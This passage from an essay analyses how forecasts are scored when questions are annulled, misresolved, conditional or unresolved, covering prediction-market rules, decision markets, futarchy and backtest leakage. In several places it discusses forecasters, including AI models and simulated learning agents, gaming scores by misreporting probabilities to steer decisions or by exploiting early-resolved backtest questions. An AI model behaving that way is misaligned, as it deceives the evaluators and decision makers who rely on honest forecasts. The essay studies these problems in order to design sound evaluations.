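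The width of the range depends on how much the forecasters disagreed. Changing one answer from Yes to No shifts the difference between their Brier scores by twice the gap between their forecasts, which is 0.40 in this example. With 8% of the questions missing, the range is 0.08 × 0.40 = 0.032 wide. If A and B had given identical forecasts on the annulled questions, the annulments could not have changed the order. The evaluator can calculate the range without knowing any of the missing answers. For the logarithmic score, the range can be much wider because its penalties have no upper limit.

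Bounds describe worst cases, which may be improbable. If B's probability of 60% was correct for every annulled question and the answers were independent, there would be six or more Nos only about 5% of the time. But annulled questions can share a cause, such as a government shutdown that stops several sets of statistics at once, and then their answers may well be the same.

Filling in answers makes most sense for questions that Metaculus would call Ambiguous rather than annulled. An annulled question may have no right answer if its criteria didn't cover what happened. An evaluator could list those questions separately, with each forecaster's predictions, and leave readers to judge.

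### What platforms do instead of annulling

Markets have tried several ways of closing a disputed contract. For a $1 contract, the table shows what each method would pay someone who bought Yes at 80 cents and someone who bought No at 20 cents.

| How the contract closes | Yes holder receives | No holder receives |
|---|---|---|
| Forced Yes | $1.00 | $0.00 |
| Forced No | $0.00 | $1.00 |
| Refund | $0.80 | $0.20 |
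| Even split | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Resolved to 75% | $0.75 | $0.25 |
| Last price, with Yes at 26 cents | $0.26 | $0.74 |

Resolving a Manifold market N/A refunds traders by reversing every trade and, according to Manifold's *Market details*, takes back profits from selling shares. A trader who correctly predicted a price movement and cashed out months ago can therefore lose her gains, which dreev says invariably surprises people. He also worries that traders will put less work into a market if they think it may resolve N/A.

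Refunds help whoever is about to lose. If the answer is going to be No, an annulment gains the Yes holder in the table 80 cents, and the No holder gives up 80 cents of profit. In the essay's example, someone creates a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas and bets everything on Yes. If aliens come, she wins a fortune. If they don't, she points out that the question never specified extraterrestrial aliens, starts a debate about fairness, and proposes refunding everyone.

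Suppose an event has a 10% chance and half of the losing Yes bets are refunded. With a1 at 0 and a0 at 50%, the annulment formula gives a fair Yes price of 0.10/(0.10 + 0.45), or 18 cents instead of 10. Traders can try to get such refunds even in markets they don't own. A commenter describes people who notice an ambiguity, bet on the more lucrative reading without asking the creator what was meant, and plan to demand an N/A if the decision goes against them.

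In reply, dreev says that a trader's demand for an N/A is a strong signal that the market shouldn't resolve N/A. This goes too far, because winning traders have just as much reason to deny a real ambiguity. A resolver therefore learns little from who is complaining.

The temptation exists even when no money is at stake. If a forecaster's Brier score averages 0.15, her average improves whenever the evaluator annuls a question on which she would have scored worse than 0.15. That includes every question on which she gave the actual answer a probability below about 61%, even if she gave it more than 50%. A company that tests its own AI system should therefore decide which questions to annul without looking at the system's forecasts.

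Polymarket instead splits the payout evenly. UMA, which settles Polymarket's disputes, also accepts "Unknown" as an answer, according to *Market Resolution*, a technical guide. SharpAPI's *polymarket_resolution*, documentation for a data service, explains that when UMA voids a contract, for example after a cancelled match, both sides receive 50 cents. SharpAPI calls this "refund everyone", but only traders who paid 50 cents get back exactly what they paid. Someone who bought a long shot at 5 cents receives ten times her stake, so holders of cheap contracts gain the most from a void. If traders think a void is possible, they will also pay more for unlikely outcomes, and the prices will overstate those outcomes' chances.

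Forcing a Yes or No avoids these problems and keeps the question in the scored set. It works best if the criteria cover every case in advance. For instance, Polymarket's contracts on whether the price of bitcoin will rise or fall within an hour resolve Up if the price ends exactly where it started, which is fair because traders know the rule beforehand. Forcing an answer after the event brings back the unfairness that Metaculus wants to avoid. It can also put wrong answers into the scored set. If a resolver has to guess on 8 questions out of 100 and guesses right half the time, 4% of the answers will be wrong.

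A resolver can sometimes avoid the choice by resolving to a probability. dreev suggests that if an event only partly happened, the market's creator can decide that it counts as 75% Yes. Manifold explains that traders who bought Yes for less than 75 cents will then usually make a profit, and those who paid more will usually take a loss. Traders can still lobby for a higher or lower number, but less money depends on the result than in a dispute between Yes and No.

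Fractional answers also work with the Brier score. If y can be any number from 0 to 1, a forecaster minimises the expected value of (q − y)² by reporting the average value of y they expect, so honest forecasting is still the best strategy. However, fractional answers make scores look better. A forecast of 75% scores a perfect 0 if the question resolves to 75%, but would average 0.19 on an ordinary question with a 75% chance of Yes. Scores from a mix of the two kinds therefore aren't comparable with scores from ordinary questions alone.

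### Settling at the last price

Kalshi settled its Cardi B market at the last traded price. If there is no such price, or Kalshi considers it unfair, its rules let a committee divide the money, and the committee's decision is final. The last price is available at once, but traders can influence it. Someone who holds 10,000 Yes contracts gains $500 if she pushes the price up by 5 cents before trading stops.

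The last price is also a poor substitute for an outcome in an evaluation. People had already watched the show by the time Kalshi paused trading on Cardi B, so the 26 cents probably reflected guesses about how Kalshi would read its own rules. More generally, scoring an AI model against a market price measures how well it agrees with the traders, so a model that copied the price would look perfect.

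Kalshi also uses the last price for contracts about people who die, and a 2026 dispute over one of them shows how much a settlement rule can change a forecaster's record. The contract was on whether Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, would be out of office by a certain date. He was still in office when American and Israeli air strikes killed him in February. Breen reports in *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* that many traders expected a Yes, but Kalshi paid the last price before his death. The rule is meant to keep people from seeing the contract as a "death market", which is unrelated to measuring forecasts.

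PredictIt, another exchange, had a similar contract without an exception for death, and resolved it Yes. A forecaster who had given Khamenei a 10% chance of leaving office would have a Brier penalty of 0.81 on that contract, but no score in an evaluation that used Kalshi's contract and treated its settlement as an annulment. If death accounted for 8 of her 10 percentage points, her best report on the Kalshi version would have been 2/92, or about 2%.

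Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, pointed out that the exception had always been in the published rules. The company nevertheless reimbursed all fees and net losses, though some traders questioned whether they had got everything back. A proposed class action, described in Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi Sued Over Death Carveout in Iran Leader Prediction Market* (2026), claims that Kalshi didn't adequately disclose the exception until news of the death had spread, and that it should have paid out. The reimbursements may have been fair to confused customers, but if traders came to expect them, they could bet on confusing markets without worrying about losses.

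A neater solution would be to make annulment an outcome that people can forecast. One proposal on Manifold would let traders buy "N/A shares", which would pay out if the market ended in N/A, so that nobody would have to reverse earlier trades. An evaluator could likewise ask for three probabilities and score them with a proper rule. In the example with a 30% chance of Yes, the honest answers would be 18% for a scored Yes, 66.5% for a scored No and 15.5% for annulment. The evaluator still couldn't work out the 30% from these figures alone, because they describe how the question will resolve, which can differ from what happens.

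### Wrong answers in the scored set

A wrong resolution does more damage than an annulment because it rewards the wrong forecast. Let η (the Greek letter eta) be the chance that the resolver records the opposite of the true answer. A recorded Yes can be a true Yes that the resolver got right, which has probability p(1 − η), or a true No that the resolver got wrong, which has probability (1 − p)η. Together they make

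η + (1 − 2η)p.

A proper scoring rule rewards reporting the true probability of whatever the evaluator scores, so this is now the best report. If η is 5%, close to the error rate that Bosse and colleagues estimated for their AI resolver, a forecaster who believes 30% should report 32%, and one who believes 99% should report about 94%.

Wrongly resolved questions matter more for better forecasters. Consider a forecaster who knows every outcome and always reports either 99.9% or 0.1%. If 5% of the questions are resolved wrongly, her average logarithmic penalty is 0.35. A forecaster with the same knowledge who always reports either 95% or 5% has an average penalty of 0.20. Their Brier scores are almost equal, at 0.050 and 0.048.

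One might think that this hardly matters if near-certain questions are rare. Paleka and colleagues answer this objection with a model in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Write A for η + (1 − 2η)p. A forecaster who reports p has an expected logarithmic penalty of

−A ln p − (1 − A) ln(1 − p).

The average over all questions is the integral of this expression from 0 to 1. The integral of −ln p is 1 and the integral of −p ln p is 1/4, so the first term contributes η + (1 − 2η)/4 = 1/4 + η/2. By symmetry the second term contributes the same amount, so the total is 1/2 + η.

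Now suppose the forecaster "clamps" her forecasts to the range from t to 1 − t. She reports t whenever she believes something lower, and 1 − t whenever she believes something higher. Her average penalty becomes

1/2 + η − t(1 + 2η) − ln(1 − t).

The derivative with respect to t is −(1 + 2η) + 1/(1 − t), which is zero when

t = 2η/(1 + 2η).

At that value the penalty is 1/2 − η + ln(1 + 2η), which is always lower than 1/2 + η because ln(1 + 2η) is less than 2η. For η = 0.05, t is about 0.09, and the expected penalty falls from 0.550 to 0.545.

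The best limit is 9%, higher than the 5% error rate, because a clamping forecaster gives the same report for every question below the limit. The true probabilities of those questions average about 4.5%, and after errors the resolver records a Yes for about 9% of them. A forecaster who instead adjusted each forecast to η + (1 − 2η)p would do slightly better still, with an average penalty of 0.543.

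The gain from clamping shrinks quickly as resolvers improve, from 0.005 at a 5% error rate to 0.0002 at 1%. Paleka and colleagues mention an earlier study that reported error rates of 1% to 5% for a resolver using the search tool Perplexity, so real evaluations could fall anywhere in that range. The gain would be larger in a question set with many near-certain answers than in their evenly spread model.

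They also assume that Yes and No answers are equally likely to be wrong, which is unrealistic for a resolver that relies on news reports. If the resolver misses 30% of the events that happen and makes no other mistakes, the forecast that scores best on average for an event with a 30% chance is 21%, almost the same as in the annulment example. A model that scores better after lowering its forecasts might have become better at predicting events, or it might have adapted to missed events or annulments.

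Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration (whether events given 70% happen about 70% of the time) together. They don't propose a scoring rule that corrects for wrong answers, since such a rule would depend on how the errors arose in each dataset. Resolvers can also plan for corrections. Metaculus notes, for example, that an election question may resolve on the first results and specify that the resolution will change if the final count differs.

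Evaluators who recheck answers by hand should choose the questions at random. If they recheck only those where a confident forecast was scored as wrong, they will find many of the errors, but only ones that hurt the forecaster. The errors that helped her will remain, so her corrected score will be too good.

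## Conditional and counterfactual questions that never resolve

Conditional questions are often the most useful, because anyone choosing between two policies wants to know what each would lead to. But a conditional question goes unscored if its condition fails, and only one policy will go ahead, so at most one of the two forecasts will ever be scored.

### Conditional pairs

A conditional pair on Metaculus links two existing binary questions, a parent (will A happen?) and a child (will B happen?). The forecaster gives one probability for B if the parent resolves Yes and another if it resolves No. Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition is met.

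If forecasters can't influence A, annulling an "if A" question when A doesn't happen gives them no reason to misreport their forecasts, because the question covers only cases in which A happens.

Conditional questions that never resolve reduce the amount of scored data. If A has a 5% chance, only about one "if A" forecast in twenty gets a score, so an evaluator needs about 2,000 question pairs to get 100 scored "if A" answers, and about 20,000 to get the 1,000 that FutureSearch considers a minimum. A language model could answer that many quickly, but somebody would still have to write them and wait to see whether the conditions occur.

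When pairs share a parent, the number of "if A" scores is less predictable. Suppose the 2,000 pairs consist of 40 independent parents with 50 children each, and each parent has a 5% chance of happening. There is a 13% chance (0.95 to the power 40) that none of the parents happens, which would leave the evaluator with no "if A" scores.

Rare conditions also weaken the incentive to forecast carefully. An error that worsens the expected Brier score by 0.01 on an ordinary question worsens it by only 0.0005 on a question with a 5% chance of counting. A forecaster with limited time will sensibly spend it on the other question in the pair.

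Rewriting a conditional question doesn't recover the data lost when its condition fails. The economist Robin Hanson's slides *Conditional Markets* break a conditional forecast into contracts that always settle. One pays $1 if the United States moves its troops, and another pays $1 if it moves them and war follows. If the first costs 20 cents and the second 5 cents, the implied chance of war given the move is 5/20, or 25%. But if the troops stay put, both contracts pay nothing, and nobody learns whether 25% was a good estimate.

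### Forecasts that steer the decision

A forecaster can influence whether the condition is met if someone will act on her forecast. Suppose an expert advises on two actions and believes that A would succeed with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.1. The decision maker takes the action with the higher reported probability and gives the expert a Brier score for that action alone.

If the expert is honest, the decision maker takes A, and the expert's expected penalty is 0.25. But the expert can report 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B. The decision maker then takes B, and the expert's expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. The lie cuts the chance of success from 50% to 10%, and since nobody takes A, nobody discovers that the forecast for A was false.

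This expert prefers B because it will almost certainly fail, so its outcome is easy to forecast. A different reward might remove that preference. In 1999 Hanson proposed "decision markets", in which people trade on the results of each possible action, the decision maker acts on the prices, and the markets on the other actions become void. In one common version, each participant is paid according to how much her forecast improves on the previous one, so she has no special reason to prefer a predictable action.

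Participants can still gain by lying. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, describe a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes the right figures are 70% for A and 80% for B. If she corrects A's figure, the manager still hires B, and she earns nothing because she didn't improve B's forecast. If she also lowers B's figure below 70%, the manager hires A, and she can expect a reward for her correction.

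The manager in that example loses ten percentage points, but the loss can be much smaller. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (York, Dahleh and Parkes, 2021) gives a case from lending. A lender can fund one of two borrowers, whose current repayment forecasts are 80% and 60%. Someone who knows both borrowers believes the chances are 90% and 89%. She does best by raising the second forecast to 89% and leaving the first alone, because an improvement of 29 points earns more than one of 10. Her report on the second borrower is honest, but she withholds what she believes about the first, so the lender funds a borrower who is one point less likely to repay.

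Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, tested whether simple learning programs would discover such tricks. The programs advised a decision maker choosing between two urns. Two-thirds of the balls in a good urn were red, compared with one-third in a bad urn. Each program drew a ball in private, reported the probability that each urn was good, and adjusted its behaviour to raise its score. The decision maker always picked the urn with the higher final probability.

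When a single program gave the advice, most runs ended in honest reports, although lying would have scored higher. In other runs, a program that drew a red ball from one urn learned to understate its estimate for the other urn, even though it had no new information about that urn. The corresponding lie after a blue ball never appeared. That lie has to be large to change the decision, and a smaller one only loses points, so a program that improves in small steps doesn't reach it.

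When three programs reported in turn, the first exaggerated both urns' chances and earned most of the reward. The other two corrected the exaggeration, and the final probabilities were surprisingly accurate. This is only weak reassurance about more capable advisers, because each program had just a dozen adjustable weights. A language model that could reason about the scoring rule might work out the large lie directly.

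### Why every action needs a chance

Chen and colleagues proved in 2011 that a strictly proper way to score the forecasts exists if and only if the decision rule gives every available action a positive chance, whatever the forecasts are. They call this property "full support".

One direction of the proof supposes that, after some set of final forecasts, the decision maker would never take action k. Two experts might agree about everything except what would happen if k were taken. Any given report has the same expected score for both, because k's outcome never affects the score. A report that is best for one is therefore best for the other, but it can't match the beliefs of both.

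For the other direction, Chen and colleagues construct a score that works. When the decision maker takes an action that she had probability d of taking, she divides the forecast's ordinary score by d. If an action has a 10% chance, its score is multiplied by ten but counted only a tenth of the time. The two effects cancel, so the expected total is the sum of the expected scores for all the actions, as if the decision maker could take every action and observe the results.

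Suppose the decision maker in the first example takes the better-looking action 90% of the time and the other action 10% of the time. The table gives the expert's expected penalty for telling the truth and for reporting A at 0.05.

| Decision and scoring | Truth | Lie |
|---|---|---|
| Always the better-looking action | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Better-looking action 90% of the time, no weights | 0.23 | 0.13 |
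| Better-looking action 90% of the time, with weights | 0.34 | 0.54 |

With weights, the penalty for telling the truth is 0.25 for A plus 0.09 for B, or 0.34. Lying adds (0.5 − 0.05)², about 0.20, to the penalty for A and leaves the penalty for B unchanged. The middle row shows that randomising isn't enough by itself. The expert still gains from lying because the decision maker rarely tests the lie, and the weights compensate for how rarely it is tested.

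In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, an expanded version of the work, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be graded, students will neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being graded and dividing the graded question's mark by that chance.

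Statisticians call the method inverse probability weighting, and an evaluator can use it even if no expert is trying to manipulate anything. Suppose a company makes 1,000 similar choices between two options. It takes the option its AI adviser prefers 90% of the time and the other option 10% of the time, at random. The adviser's forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.15 on the 900 preferred options and 0.30 on the 100 others. The plain average is 0.165. The weighted average is

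(900 × 0.15/0.9 + 100 × 0.30/0.1) / 2,000 = 0.225.

This estimate covers all 2,000 forecasts, including the half that nobody could test. If the company had always followed the adviser, no weighting could have produced it, because there would have been no results from the other options.

The theorem assumes that experts care only about their average reward. In the example, an honest expert has a 1% chance of a penalty of 8.1, incurred if the decision maker happens to take B and B succeeds. An expert who dislikes such gambles might refuse to take part. The theorem also considers each forecast separately, so an expert who forecasts repeatedly may still gain by misleading others and correcting them later.

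### What randomising costs

To keep the expert honest, the decision maker must sometimes take an action she believes is worse. If she follows the advice 90% of the time and goes against it 10% of the time, her chance of success falls from 50% to 46%. Wang and Pfeiffer's programs learned to report almost perfectly under such a split, but the decision maker still chose good urns less often than an ideal observer, because she sometimes went against the advice.

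A smaller random share means larger weights. With a 99/1 split, the chance of success is 49.6%, but the expert's worst penalty in the honest case rises from 8.1 to 81. In a market where the decision maker pays for improvements, she faces a similar risk, and her possible loss grows without limit as the smallest chance of choosing any action approaches zero. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest starting from a budget. If the largest unweighted payment for an action is $50 and the decision maker can afford $1,000, that action needs at least a 5% chance of being chosen. She can give all the remaining probability to the best action.

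Carrying out the random choice may be harder than paying for it. Chen and colleagues concede that a manager who hires the slower developer because of a dice roll is "simply not credible". If the experts expect her to ignore the dice, they have the same reason to lie as before. The 2014 paper relaxes the requirement slightly, so that the decision maker needn't fix the chances in advance as long as the experts trust that every action will have some chance of being chosen.

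Ordinary traders might also find weighted scores confusing. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, turn the scores into contracts. If an action has a 10% chance of being chosen, a contract on its success pays $10 instead of $1, but only if the decision maker takes the action and it succeeds. At a 50% chance of success, the contract is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × $10 = 50 cents, the same as an ordinary contract. Buyers get no refund if the decision maker does something else, so most of them will lose their stake even when their forecasts are good.

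York and colleagues avoid the need for a random choice by having everyone report at the same time. A person who recommends borrowers doesn't know what the others will say, so from her point of view any borrower might still get the loan. That uncertainty replaces the random choice, so the lender can fund the best borrowers. This wouldn't work with a single well-informed adviser, who would know how her report would affect the decision.

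A decision maker with one adviser can instead ask her which action to take and pay her a share of the result. The 2014 paper shows that this can produce honest recommendations without randomising, including for a decision maker who wants the highest expected value. But an evaluator of forecasts wants a tested probability for each action, which a recommendation doesn't include.

### Forecasting a proxy

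Another way to avoid randomizing the decision is to score forecasts of something the decision maker will observe whatever she does. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, consider a company choosing which of two products to make. The decision maker has secret, imperfect evidence about one of them, perhaps the result of a small consumer test, and asks experts to predict it. She scores their predictions against this evidence immediately, then uses everything she knows to pick the better product.

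The experts' scores don't depend on the decision, so they can't escape a bad score by changing it. But they shouldn't know which product the evidence concerns, or they would have no reason to be careful about the other one. The randomness the theorem requires is still there, but it now affects which forecast gets tested and doesn't force anyone to make the worse product.

In their simulation, the evidence is favourable two-thirds of the time for a product that would succeed and one-third of the time for one that would fail. If a product's chance of success is p, the chance of favourable evidence is

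(2/3)p + (1/3)(1 − p) = (1 + p)/3.

Beliefs of 50% and 5% about success therefore become forecasts of 50% and 35% about the evidence. The gap shrinks to a third, and the Brier penalty for a false report shrinks to a ninth. An evaluator therefore needs more cases to tell good experts from bad ones.

After about five million rounds of training, three simulated experts and a simulated decision maker chose as well as a statistical model with access to all the evidence. The simulation assumed that everyone's evidence was independent given the product's true quality, but real experts often read the same reports. Wang and Pfeiffer also left open how the method would work with people.

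A bigger limitation is that experts earn nothing for knowledge that the proxy doesn't reflect. An expert who knows that a competitor is about to launch a better product can predict poor sales, but this knowledge won't help her predict the result of a consumer test run last month. For a decision maker with no evidence of her own, Wang and Pfeiffer propose getting it from one expert in exchange for a share of the profit, or from two experts whose answers she compares.

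### Conditional forecasts and causes

Even an honest and accurate conditional forecast can lead to a bad decision. "B is likely if A happens" doesn't mean that A would cause B, because both may have a common cause. Dynomight's blog post *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) gives the example of vitamin D. People with high levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking the vitamin reduces the risk only a little, if at all.

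Hanson has long wanted to use conditional markets to judge chief executives. Open Philanthropy (2014) describes his plan for markets on the stock price of every Fortune 500 company, conditional on whether its chief executive leaves in the next quarter. He guessed that starting them would cost about $1 million. If 3% of chief executives left in a quarter, about 15 of the 500 markets conditional on a departure would resolve and the other 485 would be void.

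A made-up example shows how those 15 could mislead. Suppose 30% of companies are secretly in trouble. A troubled company has a 20% chance of a good year if it keeps its chief executive and 30% if it replaces her. For a healthy company the chances are 70% and 80%, so replacing the chief executive adds ten percentage points in both groups. The boards know which companies are in trouble, and they replace 80% of chief executives at those companies but only 10% at healthy ones.

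Of 1,000 companies, 310 replace their chief executive. Of these, 240 are troubled and 70 are healthy, and 0.3 × 240 + 0.8 × 70 = 128 have a good year, or 41%. The other 690 companies keep theirs. Of these, 60 are troubled and 630 are healthy, and 453 have a good year, or 66%. A forecaster who knew only these totals should give a 41% chance of a good year if the chief executive leaves and 66% if she stays, because those forecasts have the best possible expected scores. Anyone who read them as advice would keep every chief executive, although replacement helps in every case.

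### The dispute over futarchy

Futarchy is Hanson's proposal to use conditional markets to choose policies. People would vote on what they want to achieve, traders would bet on which policy would achieve it, and the policy with the better price would be adopted. A defender can argue that this solves the chief executive problem because, if the decision depends only on the price, no board is acting on secret knowledge, and so there is no hidden common cause.

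Dynomight replies that letting the market decide doesn't remove the problem, because a trader's bet still counts only if the policy goes ahead. Prices can move between her bet and the decision, so she should ask how well the policy will do in cases where later traders also favour it.

We can test this argument with a small example. Policy A is known to have a 60% chance of success. Policy B has a 55% chance of being certain to succeed and a 45% chance of being certain to fail. There is a 50% chance that the truth about B will come out before the decision. Traders get a refund if the policy they bet on isn't adopted. For now, assume that nobody trades again unless news arrives.

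Consider 1,000 such cases. In 275, good news arrives and B wins. In 225, bad news arrives and A wins. In the other 500, there is no news and the choice depends on the early prices. If B wins those too, it goes ahead 775 times and succeeds 550 times, so a contract on its success is worth 71 cents. That is higher than A's 60 cents, so B does win when there is no news, and the price is self-consistent. But B has only a 55% chance of success in those 500 cases, so the market has picked the worse policy even though no trader has lied or made a mistake.

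Hanson accepts that such a gap can arise. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he writes that decision makers want to know what each choice would cause, while decision markets estimate what will happen conditional on each choice. His slides had already listed the bias as a potential problem. He disagrees about how serious it is, and titled his reply *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. He recommends that decision makers announce when they will decide, let insiders trade, and make some decisions at random.

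All three remedies work in the examples. If the traders learn that no more news is coming and can trade once more, B's price falls to 55 cents and A wins. If the board members could trade, prices would reflect which companies were in trouble, and each company's market would show the true ten-point benefit of a new chief executive. If a coin flip sometimes chose the policy, B's price would be 55 cents in contracts that counted only after a flip.

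Each remedy also has a drawback. An organisation doesn't always control when news arrives. Letting insiders bet on decisions they help make creates the same conflict of interest that UMA's voters have. Random decisions sometimes go wrong, for the same reasons as in the full-support theorem. This flaw seems minor for a company that makes the same kind of choice hundreds of times and can risk randomising a few, but it is more serious for a government deciding once whether to go to war.

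Some critics think the problem is more fundamental. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* claims that traders can profit by betting on an organisation's general health while the organisation is harmed by the bad policies that result. The post credits earlier versions of the argument to several writers from 2015 onwards. Suppose thriving companies are more likely to build grand headquarters. A contract conditional on building one would then be worth more than a contract conditional on not building, even if the building wasted money. This requires traders to expect the decision to depend on how the company is doing, which is what Hanson's remedies try to prevent.

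An evaluator who only wants to know who forecasts well can avoid the dispute. She can score forecasts of B "if A" as claims about what happens when A happens, and the best forecasters will be those who understand every link between A and B, including common causes. The score doesn't show who best understands what A would cause. An AI system could do well on thousands of conditional pairs by learning which events tend to occur together, and still give poor advice.

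### Counterfactual questions and randomised trials

When the condition of one question in a pair of conditional questions fails, that question is annulled and becomes a question about a counterfactual. For example, if a company released an AI model in June, people can still ask whether a rival would have rushed out its own model had the company released in March. Because the March release never took place, this question has no answer, whereas an ambiguous question has one that nobody can establish and a question about 2100 has one that people can wait for.

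People still have good reasons to believe some counterfactuals, from similar releases, the rival's internal emails or a simulation. But a score based on any of these would measure agreement with somebody's reasoning, not with an outcome.

Randomised trials come closest to observing both branches. Suppose a company tosses a coin for each programmer to decide who gets a new AI assistant. Of those with the assistant, 60% finish a project on time, compared with 50% of those without it. Because the coin toss was unrelated to skill, the company can conclude that the assistant raises the rate by about ten percentage points on average. A forecaster who predicted a ten-point increase was right about the assistant's causal effect.

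An evaluator can't determine from the trial what would have happened to any one person under the other condition. Suppose Anna had the assistant and finished on time, and the question is whether she would have done so without it. If the assistant helped 10% of programmers and hurt nobody, everyone who would have finished on time alone also finished on time with it, and the chance for someone in Anna's position is 50/60, or 83%. If it helped 50% and hurt 40%, only 10% of programmers would finish on time both with and without it, and the chance is 10/60, or 17%. Both cases would produce the same rates in the trial, 60% on time with the assistant and 50% without, however many people took part. An evaluator therefore can't use this kind of trial data to decide whether 20% or 80% was the better forecast for Anna.

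An evaluator can still compare forecasts of the assistant's effect across many people by inverse probability weighting. She assigns 2 to each programmer who had the assistant and finished on time, −2 to each who finished on time without it, and 0 to everyone who finished late. The expected average is

0.5 × 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1,

which is the true effect. She can then score each predicted effect by its squared distance from these numbers, and honest forecasters will do best on average.

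The numbers vary so much from person to person that the comparison needs a lot of data. A forecaster who predicts 0.1 for everyone beats one who predicts 0 by only 0.01 on average, so the evaluator needs about 3,500 programmers before that lead is twice its standard error. The result also applies only to people and conditions like those in the trial. For a single event, such as a war or the first release of a new kind of AI system, someone could choose the branch by flipping a coin, but no one would observe the other branch.

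### Conditional trees

Conditional forecasts can be worth collecting even if nobody expects to score most of them. In a conditional tree, forecasters start with a distant question and look for earlier events that would change their answer. They then give a probability for each event, and for the distant outcome if the event happens and if it doesn't. The Forecasting Research Institute has used such trees to look for early questions that bear on catastrophic risk from AI.

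Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance to an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 20% chance to a certain warning sign by 2030. She would raise her catastrophe estimate to 13% if the sign appears and lower it to 3% if it doesn't. These estimates are consistent, because 0.2 × 0.13 + 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.05.

Her answers also show how much the warning sign matters. The expected squared change in her estimate is

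0.2 × (0.13 − 0.05)² + 0.8 × (0.03 − 0.05)² = 0.0016.

If her probabilities are right, learning whether the sign had appeared would improve her expected Brier score on the distant question by this amount. Another event might have a 50% chance but move her estimate only to 6% or 4%. Its value would be 0.0001, a sixteenth as much. Someone with limited time would therefore do better to watch for the warning sign, even though the other event is more uncertain.

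Adding levels to a tree makes the scoring problem worse. If a final branch requires three successive events, each with a 20% chance given the ones before, only 0.8% of such branches will be reached. An evaluator would need 12,500 such trees to get 100 scored answers.

In 2030 an evaluator can score the 20% and check whether the forecaster changes her estimate to 13% or 3%. Those checks test whether the forecaster predicts warning signs well and does what she said she would, but not whether the warning sign has anything to do with catastrophe. One of the two conditional estimates can never be scored, because its condition will turn out false in 2030, and the other can't be scored until 2100.

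## Questions that resolve too late to be scored

Evaluators don't want to wait ten years to score a forecast, let alone until 2100. If they compute scores early, some questions will still be open. Statisticians call such questions censored, a term they also use for patients who are still alive when a medical study ends. Leaving these questions out shrinks the sample. It also biases the average score, because a question can often resolve one way years before it could resolve the other.

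### Why early answers are mostly Yes

A question like "Will X happen by 2036?" resolves Yes in 2028 if X happens that year, but it usually can't resolve No until the deadline.

Suppose someone asks 100 such questions at the start of 2026, and 40 of the events will happen, spread evenly over ten years. After three years, 12 questions have resolved Yes and none has resolved No. A forecaster who gave every question a 40% chance is well calibrated, but her average Brier score after three years is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. Once all 100 questions have resolved, her average will be 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24.

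Waiting a few more years doesn't help. After nine years, 36 questions have resolved Yes and none has resolved No, so her score is still 0.36. Someone who gave every question 90% has an excellent score of 0.01 until the deadline, when it worsens to 0.49.

A question such as "Will the ceasefire last until 2030?" can resolve No at any time but Yes only in 2030. Mixing such questions with ones that can resolve Yes early but No only at the deadline makes the numbers of Yes and No answers look more balanced. Early scores still favour forecasters who expect change, because the early answers to both kinds of question come from situations that changed.

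A question writer can avoid part of the problem by asking for the probability that each event happens by each of several dates. A forecaster who expects 40 of the 100 events to happen, spread evenly over the ten years, should give each a 12% chance of happening in the first three. The evaluator can score that forecast on all 100 questions after three years, and its expected score is 0.12 × 0.88, or about 0.11. This score covers only the first three years, so two forecasters who agree about those years but disagree about the next seven will tie.

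### Backtests that give the answer away

Developers of AI forecasters are especially reluctant to wait for questions to resolve. FutureSearch (2026) describes live rankings as "the slowest feedback loop in AI" and developed its forecasting bot mostly on questions that had already resolved. This is called backtesting, and the model is meant to use only information that was available before the answer was known.

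Leaving unresolved questions out of a backtest can give away the answers to those that remain. Paleka and colleagues imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller already knows the answer, it must be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2040. They also give a more realistic example, a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a backtest run in 2025 can include the question only if the answer is no. A model can therefore get it right from the date of the backtest, without any information about her health.

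Some published datasets include questions that resolved before their deadlines. One, by Halawi and colleagues, contains questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" At least 3.8% of its questions had resolved early, so a model could answer them just by knowing that they had. In another dataset, by Tao and colleagues, the share was at least 10%.

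These percentages are large enough to matter. If a model would normally average a Brier score of 0.20 but gets a perfect 0 on 3.8% of the questions, its average improves by about 0.008. At 10% it improves by 0.02, twice the expected penalty for forecasting 60% when the true chance is 70%. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that models exploited the shortcut, and note that rankings might not change if all models benefit equally. But a model trained on resolved questions could learn the pattern without reasoning about dates, because a question with a distant deadline is usually in such a dataset because the event has already happened.

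*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, describes a partial precaution. The researchers selected 322 questions from a prediction market and chose five forecast dates for each, between the market's opening and its resolution. They gave the model only the market's originally posted closing date. This hides how early the question resolved, but a model can still infer from signs of a backtest that the question has an answer.

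Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which the evaluator could have checked every possible answer by the scoring date. A question therefore qualifies only after its deadline, even if it resolved earlier. The Sudan question does not qualify until 2036, although it already has an answer. The question about the Queen did not qualify in 2025 but would after her hundredth birthday in 2026.

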